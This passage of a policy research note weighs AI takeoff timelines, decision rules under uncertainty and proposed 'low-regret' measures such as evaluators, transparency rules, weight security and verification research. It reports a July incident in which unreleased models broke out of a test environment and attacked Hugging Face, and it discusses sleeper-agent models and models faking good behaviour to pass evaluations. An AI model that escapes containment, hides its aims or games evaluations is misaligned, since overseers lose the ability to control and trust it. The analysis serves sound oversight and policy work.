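Preventing AI systems from seizing control is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two of the note's contributors therefore estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover on each timeline. Each multiplied four probabilities: that society avoids an extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, gives influence to people with good enough values, and doesn't later go wrong in working out or combining those values. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 for the same years.

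On these estimates, the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more than on long ones. Short timelines do worse mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power, and long ones because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to have more influence. Long timelines would rate higher if Chinese influence were less harmful than the estimates assume. The 90% figure also seems to contain an arithmetic error. The first contributor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, and correcting this would lower the figure to 75%.

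Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by two percentage points on the 2027 timeline or by one point on the 2035 timeline. Under the first contributor's values, the researcher has about 1.6 times as much leverage on the 2027 timeline. But if the 2035 timeline is twice as likely, preparing for it has the higher expected value.

Forethought concludes that people who want to prevent an AI takeover, already know the field and can start work now should probably focus on short timelines. Donors with the same aim should focus on timelines of around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and they may later be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Work on making the future better if no takeover happens, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, suits timelines of ten years or more, when society is more likely to avoid a takeover.

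Forethought has little confidence in the numbers. It calls the work a rough research note, and its contributors describe several inputs as guesses. They had expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, but now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put short timelines first. The distinction between likelihood and leverage is more useful than the estimates. A likely takeoff may deserve a smaller share of a budget than its probability suggests if the money could achieve little in that scenario.

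### Option value and packages

Waiting can be better than any of the three policies if it brings information. Suppose a government does nothing for a year and then learns which trajectory it is on. If it acts then, it gets 80% of the best payoff in a plateau or under steady progress, but nothing in a takeoff, because by then it is too late. At a 10% chance of takeoff, waiting is worth 5.8 units on average, while adopting the plateau bet immediately is worth 4.2. Most of waiting's advantage comes from avoiding the plateau bet's loss in a takeoff. At a 30% chance, waiting is worth 4.5 units, while the takeoff bet is worth 8.5.

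Option value is the extra value of being able to choose later. It is greatest for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. It disappears if the government learns nothing while waiting, or waits until the policy can no longer work.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to American security. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options as possible. Because their strategy neither tries to win the race nor slows it down, it keeps options open for dealing with a rival's AI but would not gain time for anyone who needed a slower takeoff.

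A government can also combine a risky policy with a second measure that reduces its harm in the bad case. Suppose adding a safeguard to the plateau bet lowers its value by 2 units on every trajectory but prevents 33 units of harm in a takeoff. The package is worth 8 in a plateau, 4 under steady progress and 1 in a takeoff, so it helps on every trajectory. It has a higher expected value than any of the three original policies when the chance of takeoff is between 6% and 22%.

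The safeguard has to work in the future it is meant for, and usually nobody has tested it there. If it has only an even chance of working, the package's average payoff in a takeoff falls from 1 to −15.5, and the package is the best choice only between about 12% and 14%. Plan A has this weakness, since it combines a huge increase in chips with kill switches that leaders might hesitate to use. A legislature may also pass the popular half of a package and drop the half that made it safe.

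### When a new argument reverses the sign

Every rule so far takes the payoffs as given. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) asks what to do when a new argument might completely change those payoffs. He calls an argument a crucial consideration if it would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts. He compares discovering one to being a hiker who, after carefully adjusting a route, notices that the compass needle has come loose.

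Several such arguments can keep reversing the advice. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. It could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, which favors funding it, but the terrible weapons it could also produce are a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, however, irresponsible ones will develop it, which favors funding again. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only shortens the time to prepare. Then again, perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, and a project that began early would take longer, which would leave more time. Finally, it may be better for superintelligence to come first, because it could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology couldn't deal with those of superintelligence. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the arguments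 end there.

He applies the same approach to computer hardware and guesses that slower progress would be better. Faster computers would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI, and might let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. But he would reconsider if another technology were about to cause human extinction, since AI might then be worth trying as a last resort.

Bostrom's advice on AI has also varied with his premises. In a 2014 talk, he said AI should probably arrive somewhat later than it would by default. Under his 2026 model, it is often better to reach human-level AI sooner and pause afterwards. The two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, because the model counts only people alive now, while the talk was mostly about the very long-term future. But someone who followed each in turn would have pushed AI development in opposite directions.

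He advises avoiding hasty and irreversible actions, paying for more analysis, and changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require. If earlier arguments have repeatedly been overturned, the latest one may be too. He also suggests improving society's general ability to think through such questions, although he accepts that another crucial consideration could count against even that.

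### Cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), separates harmless ignorance about the future from a more troubling kind. In the harmless kind, helping somebody across a road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator, but so could not helping, just as easily. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so they give no reason to act differently.

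"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be good, different reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetric, so nobody can assume they cancel. Chip export controls are similar. They may preserve a lead that allows time for safety work, and they may make a joint halt with China harder to agree, but these effects have little in common by which to compare them.

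One reply is that a rational person must settle on a probability and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but also explores using a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports any chance of takeoff from 5% to 30%. Each of the three policies in the table is best somewhere in that range, and none of the following three views identifies which one a government should choose. A permissive rule allows any policy that no single alternative beats throughout the range, so it allows all three. A strict rule allows only a policy that nothing beats anywhere in the range, so it allows none. The third view is that there is no definite fact about which policies are permissible, which Greaves finds more promising as an explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

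Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that the permissive rule is plausible but conflicts with many priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. If that is right, the rule would also undermine confident rankings of AI policies by their effects on the distant future.

Greaves also offers the reassurance that choosing a career or deciding whether to go to war has the same structure, and most people accept that such choices need some judgement without being paralysed. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, responds with the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive causes, whose effects depend on many details of the circumstances, and insensitive ones. The distinction is useful for comparing AI policies. Publishing a model's weights makes it impossible to recall in almost any circumstances, so a government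 can rely on that prediction more than on a prediction that chip controls will lead to a stronger Chinese industry, which depends on Chinese politics, memory production and much else.

### Whether a robust choice is wise or timid

In a takeoff, the modest policy gains 37 units less than the takeoff bet. If the takeoff bet gained 4,000 units instead of 40, it would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of takeoff exceeded about 0.2%. Choosing the modest policy at a 10% chance would mean giving up almost 4,000 units in a takeoff to avoid being 8 units worse off otherwise. That would be timid, and it couldn't be justified by calling the chance of takeoff minute, since many people in this debate put it at several per cent or more.

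A policy that helps on every trajectory also isn't necessarily the cautious choice for the world. If a takeoff is 100 units worse than a plateau before any policy, the worst case is −97 under the modest policy and −60 under the takeoff bet. Someone who most wants to avoid a terrible outcome should therefore prefer the takeoff bet, and the modest policy looks safe only to someone whose main concern is not having done harm.

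*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas et al., 2022) shows that caution about one's own impact can conflict with wanting the world to go better. Suppose the future will be worth 0 or 10, with equal chances. A cautious policy adds 1 in both cases, so the result is 1 or 11. A bolder one adds 12 in the bad case and subtracts 9 in the good case, so the result is 12 or 1. Each policy has an even chance of ending at 1, but the bolder one otherwise ends at 12 instead of 11. The bolder policy therefore offers the world better prospects, but a rule that rejects any policy that would make things worse in either case would reject it.

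*Better difference-making views* replies that people can care about their own impact without making this mistake, for example by comparing the whole distribution of results rather than comparing results case by case, and by not treating inaction as the default. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* discusses the view that avoiding risk can be rational even when it lowers expected value. Neither point favours the modest policy if the relevant risk is how badly the world could turn out.

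Seeking robustness can also lead to bolder action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to competing climate models and finds that it favours cutting emissions faster. Minimax regret also favoured the takeoff bet in the original table for a similar reason, because missing the large gain was the worst possible mistake.

The case for the modest policy is stronger when nobody knows whether the bold policy would help in a takeoff. A pause, for example, might prevent a disaster, or it might break down after chips have accumulated and make the disaster worse. If the bold policy is equally likely to gain or lose 40 units in a takeoff, its expected gain there is zero, and the modest policy has the higher expected value however likely a takeoff is. The same is true if the possible gain and loss are both 4,000 units.

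## Interventions proposed as good in every scenario

Several groups have listed AI policies that they think governments should adopt whether progress stalls or accelerates. All but a few are preparations, such as hiring experts, collecting information and stockpiling medical supplies. Some preparations can do net harm, though this is less likely than with bans or subsidies.

### Four lists

The longest list has 23 items. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published it on 6 August through the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Fist and Khan wrote it with Tao Burga, Olivia Scharfman, Ben Schifman, Arthur Tellis and Jonah Weinbaum. The group started from the AI employees' letter on pacing and found good evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less about how far this will speed up progress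 or how dangerous it will be. They therefore looked for "low-regret" measures that meet five criteria. A measure should:

- target only serious and irreversible harms
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

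In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found the methods for predicting AGI immature and concluded that governments should prepare for several futures rather than argue about dates. They call an investment "robust across scenarios" if it is worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technology. Their examples are institutions, which they expect to stay useful when the technology changes.

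The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) drew its recommendations from ten scenarios, including those described earlier. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* names three abilities that governments lack. CFG expects AI to disrupt society in all its scenarios, so it did not test these recommendations against a future in which little changes.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht says that people should work now on keeping governments able to make good decisions, and he thinks it is too early to write policies for superintelligence. He expects some years to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, during which governments will be willing to take drastic measures, but mass unemployment, international tension and outdated institutions may leave them unable to choose good ones. He says his argument doesn't apply if a rapid intelligence explosion is coming, so he doesn't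 claim that his recommendations suit every trajectory.

| List | Starting point | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Fist and colleagues | Five criteria for low regret | Transparency, government expertise, risk guidelines, verification, resilience, a longer US lead, diplomacy |
| Sarma and colleagues | A review of AGI forecasts | Expertise, evaluation of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums |
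| CFG | Ten scenarios | Expertise, faster policymaking, better foresight |
| Leicht | The politics of the years after human-level AI | Preparing for job losses, wide access to frontier AI, informed policymakers |

Better technical understanding within government is the only recommendation on all four lists. The lists rest on their authors' judgement, since nobody calculated how each measure would perform on each trajectory. The same is true of *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), which proposes a framework that public bodies could use whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. The framework includes a review every three or six months, so there would be one or two reviews during a six-month takeoff.

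The lists conflict on who should have access to powerful AI. Leicht wants to spread frontier AI widely, partly through competitive open-source products, so that fewer countries feel threatened. Fist and colleagues want tighter chip controls, better-guarded models and action against companies that train on American models' outputs. They estimate these measures could extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years.

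The value of chip controls depends on when a takeoff comes and on whether safety then requires an American lead or a joint halt, so they don't belong on a list of policies that are good in every scenario. Fist and colleagues also recommend more electricity and easier construction of data centres, which would leave less time to respond in a takeoff. Their recommendations deal better with a plateau. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the blog Noahpinion, proposes that data-centre developers pay into an insurance pool. If a promised site never opened, the pool would protect other electricity customers from the cost of connecting it.

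### Technical expertise in government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's main body for testing AI. Institute for Progress researchers want it to have at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. They earlier proposed giving it 184 staff. They would also place some CAISI staff inside AI companies.

More government expertise could do harm if officials who work alongside a company's staff come to share the company's outlook. A government that understands AI better could also compete more effectively in an AI race, or misuse the technology more skilfully. A larger budget doesn't guarantee good work. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticised official testing and reported that CAISI was about to get a new director.

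However, a government that doesn't understand AI can still seize control of AI companies, and it is more likely to make mistakes whatever its policy. In a plateau, the same experts could tell Congress that progress had stalled and emergency rules could be relaxed. In a takeoff, they could read a developer's evidence without waiting for an explanation. The $84 million cost is about 0.01% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest this year.

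Technical expertise in government therefore seems helpful whatever course AI progress takes. The risk of misuse is a reason to hire experts for Congress, the courts and several agencies as well as CAISI, so that people outside the executive branch can tell when that branch is abusing AI.

### Transparency rules

Outsiders can't currently tell how fast AI is speeding up its own development. In August, Fist and colleagues noted that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested faster growth since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. Data from inside the companies could help settle such disagreements. But evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

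Disclosure could be harmful in a takeoff by spreading algorithms. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish, among other things, the best way to divide compute between early training, reinforcement learning and experiments. A competitor could use this to avoid months of trial and error. More developers would then be able to start a takeoff, and a careful leader would have less time for safety work.

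Fist and colleagues reply that leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of this already, and their proposal would let developers keep recent breakthroughs secret. Anthropic seems to disagree. It redacted most of METR's best evidence, and METR quotes its explanation that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy, so its decision doesn't prove that disclosure would be dangerous. But METR still published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, which shows that a developer can disclose its rate of progress without disclosing its methods.

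Fist and colleagues recommend legal requirements that are narrower than the disclosures they hope companies will make voluntarily. Developers would have to publish how they manage risk and how they want their models to behave, report serious incidents to the government, and protect whistleblowers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, developers would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only inside the company. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's nor New York's existing law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

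Rules that require AI developers to disclose results and incidents are probably good on every trajectory, because competitors can learn little about how to train a model from an incident report, and the paperwork would cost a large developer little in a plateau. Requiring developers to publish their training methods could do more harm than good in a takeoff. Transparency laws are therefore good only if they make results and incidents public but restrict methods to officials who can keep them secret.

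### Evaluators inside developers

Giving outside evaluators deep access is one way to check secret evidence without publishing it. In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of these evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called this the key step towards verifying any commitment to pace development. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains how Anthropic is keeping its promise. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behaviour, and independence, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR publishes its own findings, which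 Anthropic can't veto, though it can require redactions.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says the access falls short of what Altman promised. The arrangement is still better than the one in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

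The main danger of evaluation is false assurance. Suppose a dangerous model does serious harm 50% of the time if everyone stays careful, and 90% of the time if customers and officials relax because an evaluator has approved it. The table shows the chance that a dangerous model does serious harm when an evaluator catches and stops some of these models.

| Share of dangerous models the evaluator catches | Chance of harm if people stay careful | Chance of harm if they relax |
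|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 50% | – |
| 20% | 40% | 72% |
| 40% | 30% | 54% |
| 60% | 20% | 36% |
| 80% | 10% | 18% |

If people relax after a model passes evaluation, the evaluation does more harm than good unless it catches at least 44% of dangerous models. A pass also gives them little reason to relax. If one model in ten is dangerous and the evaluator catches 40% of those with no false alarms, a model that passes still has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. People can usually discover such a mistake and withdraw the model in a plateau, but in a takeoff the model may already be helping to build the next model by then.

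Nobody knows what share of dangerous models today's evaluators would catch. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people speak of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science supports those terms. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on tests of its intentions may only have learned to pass them. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, but she wrote in a personal capacity. If the science is that weak, publishing the evidence matters more than publishing an evaluator's conclusion, because other researchers can check the evidence for mistakes.

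Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

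The complaint about staffing has support in Bot Mutiny, which reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

Still, METR has publicly challenged Anthropic, for instance over whether the company had crossed its own early-warning threshold. Anthropic also seems to respond to criticism. After METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with its updated review. Friendly evaluators with no legal powers have therefore given the public information it would not otherwise have had.

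The redactions are a bigger problem for the future. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the best evidence. The two studies addressed different questions, so this doesn't prove a trend. But evidence about how AI speeds up research becomes more valuable to competitors as a takeoff approaches, so companies will have more reason to hide it when the public most needs it.

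Evaluators can also become a security risk. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses. An evaluator with access to several leading laboratories would be an attractive target in a takeoff.

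Evaluation helps only if nobody treats it as a safety certificate. Evaluators should be free to publish unfavourable findings and to say what the company has redacted, as METR did. A government body should receive the unredacted version, and the law should guarantee access so that a company can't end it after a bad review. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence, which goes some way towards this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements don't yet include these legal guarantees.

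### Security for model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy without paying to train it. Fist and colleagues say that well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights from AI companies. They want American agencies to write guidelines for reaching security levels 4 and 5 on RAND's scale, which would protect against such attackers, and to build a secure data centre for the government. RAND puts the cost of a small trial site at $37–50 million and a larger one at $277–345 million.

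The larger site would cost less than 0.05% of the four technology giants' investment this year, but more than half the budget of a start-up with $500 million to spend. If every developer had to meet this standard and progress stalled, a few rich companies could face no new competitors, even after their models had become ordinary products. A security law could also stop developers from publishing models whose benefits exceed their risks.

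In a takeoff, strong security could help a company or a president keep an extreme advantage. Fist and colleagues themselves worry about a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. Security makes that gap last longer. Locked rooms and strict limits on who knows what may also make it harder for an employee to notice a secret loyalty or warn outsiders. If countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage, better security can weaken that restraint.

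But weak security is a poor defence against concentrated power, because the people most able to steal a model are other governments and well-organised criminals. Theft could also erase the lead that a careful developer was using for safety work. The July incident adds another argument for security, since strong barriers around a data centre can also help to stop a model from getting out.

Security therefore does more good than harm if the requirements depend on what a model can do and if outside evaluators and whistleblowers can still see what happens behind the security barriers. Without those conditions, security could do net harm whether AI progress plateaus or takes off. Sharing the government's secure data centre with smaller developers would reduce the advantage of the largest ones.

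### Biological and cyber defence

AI may help biological attackers more than defenders. Attackers mostly need knowledge, including practical laboratory knowledge, and AI can supply some of it. Defenders need factories, equipment and medicines, which take time to produce. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from mid-2025 showed no significant effect of AI on what novices could do, although models have since improved on every biology benchmark.

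Proposed biosecurity measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, spending $80 million a year on genetic testing of wastewater and travellers to detect new diseases, stockpiling respirators, and keeping factories ready to make medicines. They also include funding trials of far-ultraviolet lamps and other ways to clean indoor air. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone build a biological weapon.

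Some biological research can help attackers, for example if scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how to stop it. Physical defences such as respirators and clean air don't have this problem, which makes them among the strongest candidates for a policy that is good however fast AI advances. Screening DNA orders may delay honest researchers, and disease monitoring can invade privacy, but careful rules can keep both problems small.

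Computer defence is less straightforward. The Institute for Progress supports "Operation Patchlight", a three-year programme that would use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source code. Another project, "The Great Refactor", is meant to secure widely used libraries before 2030 by having AI translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws.

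The first difficulty is how fast AI's hacking ability is improving. Fist and colleagues estimate that it doubles every five months, so it would double about seven times during a three-year programme. In August, they thought the United States had about four months before Chinese organisations could widely use a model as capable as Mythos. On one measure, GLM-5.3 reached that level the same month.

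A takeoff would add the danger that, if AI rewrites the software that runs banks and power stations, a model with hidden aims could plant flaws in all of them. The programme's supporters partly recognise this. Fist and colleagues want the government to test American AI for "sleeper agents", models that behave well until something triggers them to do harm. Nobody has shown that such tests would catch a model much more capable than its testers. Having different models check one another's work would help, but not if they shared the same fault.

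Cyber defence helps only if people can check an AI's software repairs without having to trust that AI, and if users install the repairs before attackers exploit the published flaw. People would have years to do both in a plateau, but in a takeoff, a rushed rewrite could leave society more exposed than the old code did.

Successful defence may also encourage governments to let AI advance faster. Fist and colleagues say that greater resilience would raise the point at which pacing becomes necessary. That is reasonable if the defences cover the main dangers, but clean air and secure software would not stop a company from using superintelligence to seize power. Progress on one danger is therefore not a reason to relax about another.

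### Research on verifying agreements

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI research, each would need to know what the other's data centres were doing. CFG points out that satellites can find large data centres but can't reveal whether the chips inside are training a harmless chatbot or a military system. Fist and colleagues describe several possible methods:

- rerunning a small random sample of a data centre's work to check that it matches what the operator reported, much as tax inspectors check a few receipts
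- sending in an AI inspector that examines secret information, reports only whether the operator kept the agreement, and then wipes its memory
- measuring a data centre's electricity use, which gives clues about what its chips are doing.

None of these is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on AI verification. Testing is expensive because one rack of advanced AI chips can cost more than $3 million. Fist and colleagues therefore want to give researchers shared equipment and hold a competition in which teams sign mock agreements. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for catching others. The competition is a good way to find weaknesses because countries would have strong reasons to cheat on a real agreement.

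Verification could do harm if a government trusted a method that a rival could defeat, because it might stop its own country's research while the rival secretly continued. An AI inspector is especially risky, since the operator being inspected could prepare inputs that fool it. Verification technology could also let a government watch or control private computing, and if AI progress stalled, the government might keep using those powers long after anybody needed an agreement.

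The dangers of verification come mainly from using it, and research can reduce some of them. If the research fails, governments lose little money and learn not to rely on verification. If it succeeds, they could limit only the most dangerous work and leave the rest of the AI industry alone. Without verification, they might have to choose between shutting data centres and doing nothing. If AI progress plateaus, businesses that rent computing power could still benefit from better ways to prove what a chip is doing without revealing its data.

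The research is therefore probably worthwhile however fast AI progresses, though the technology remains unproven. There is a precedent for funding it early in Project Vela, an American government research programme to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But AI experiments, unlike nuclear explosions, don't produce signals that travel a long way.

### Safety research

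Almost everyone supports safety research, perhaps because it covers so many kinds of work. It includes checking models for deception, preventing them from escaping, and training chatbots to follow instructions, which also makes them better products.

A company sells more if customers trust its models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) says that outside tests help validate OpenAI's safety claims and are meant to foster trust in its evaluations and safeguards. Fist and colleagues suggest that sustaining rapid progress may require reducing risks, and they want some researchers to work on problems whose solution would let automated AI research continue. If safety work brings in more customers and removes obstacles to automation, it could make a takeoff more likely.

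A small increase in the chance of takeoff would cancel the benefit of safety research. Suppose a takeoff has a 10% chance and would cause a loss of 100 units, so the expected loss is 10. Safety research that reduces the loss to 90 lowers the expected loss to 9. If the research also raises the chance of takeoff to 11.1%, the expected loss is back to about 10. Nobody knows whether the research's real effect on the chance of takeoff is larger or smaller than this.

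Fist and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Such models could do a great deal of safety research during a takeoff, but the same skills are useful for making AI more capable. Safety research can also slow development, at least for a while, if it uncovers a fault. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents.

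An AI that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a bad owner, so in a takeoff, solving the control problem without limiting who controls the AI could help a small group seize power. That outcome is still better than an AI that nobody controls if people can later remove the group, but it may not be much better if they can't.

If AI progress plateaus, safety research is almost certainly worthwhile, because it makes AI more reliable and so more useful, and there is no takeoff for it to hasten. In a takeoff, the benefit of safety research as a whole is unproven. The case is strongest for finding faults, measuring how well safeguards work and sharing the results, since this gives people reasons to stop as well as ways to continue. It is weakest for research that mainly makes a dangerous model acceptable to customers.

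### Whether these measures matter in a rapid takeoff

Many of the measures would come too late for an early takeoff. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, while in a simple METR model, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. Governments could hire experts, require incident reports and buy respirators by 2028, but probably not much more. With four more years, they could also rewrite a lot of software and test several ways to verify agreements.

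Sarma and colleagues admit that AGI within one to four years could arrive before much of the preparation they recommend is finished, which they call a reason for urgency. Urgency helps with measures that money and political will can speed up, but building a factory or developing a mature science of AI safety may still take longer than the time available. They also suggest that governments should reconsider longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or automates more than half of AI research. By late 2026, the newest models could finish about a week's work, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development.

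The measures also leave the hardest decision, whether to redirect the riskiest research, to governments. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to set thresholds for dangerous research in advance, such as an AI finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption. But if a threshold were crossed, officials would only consider moving staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or ordinary products. They don't ask governments to commit to this, and they say that paced development might still be much faster than today's. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomes the list because it would give governments more options, but these help only if a government is willing to use one.

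In a takeoff, preparation is valuable mostly because it helps a stronger policy work. Suppose a joint halt would gain 50 units of value if both countries could verify it and nothing if they couldn't. Research that raised the chance of verification from 20% to 30% would be worth 5 units, but the research would be worth nothing if neither country would ever agree to halt.

Fist and colleagues give a political reason to prepare even if nobody is ready to support a halt. After a serious incident, frightened voters and politicians may demand immediate action, and a government without experts or plans may choose a crude response. Leicht makes a similar argument about a public angry over lost jobs. However, a government could also pass a few popular measures and tell voters that it had dealt with the danger. Respirators, incident reports and a larger CAISI would still be worth having, but none of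 them would stop a company from letting its best model build the next one.
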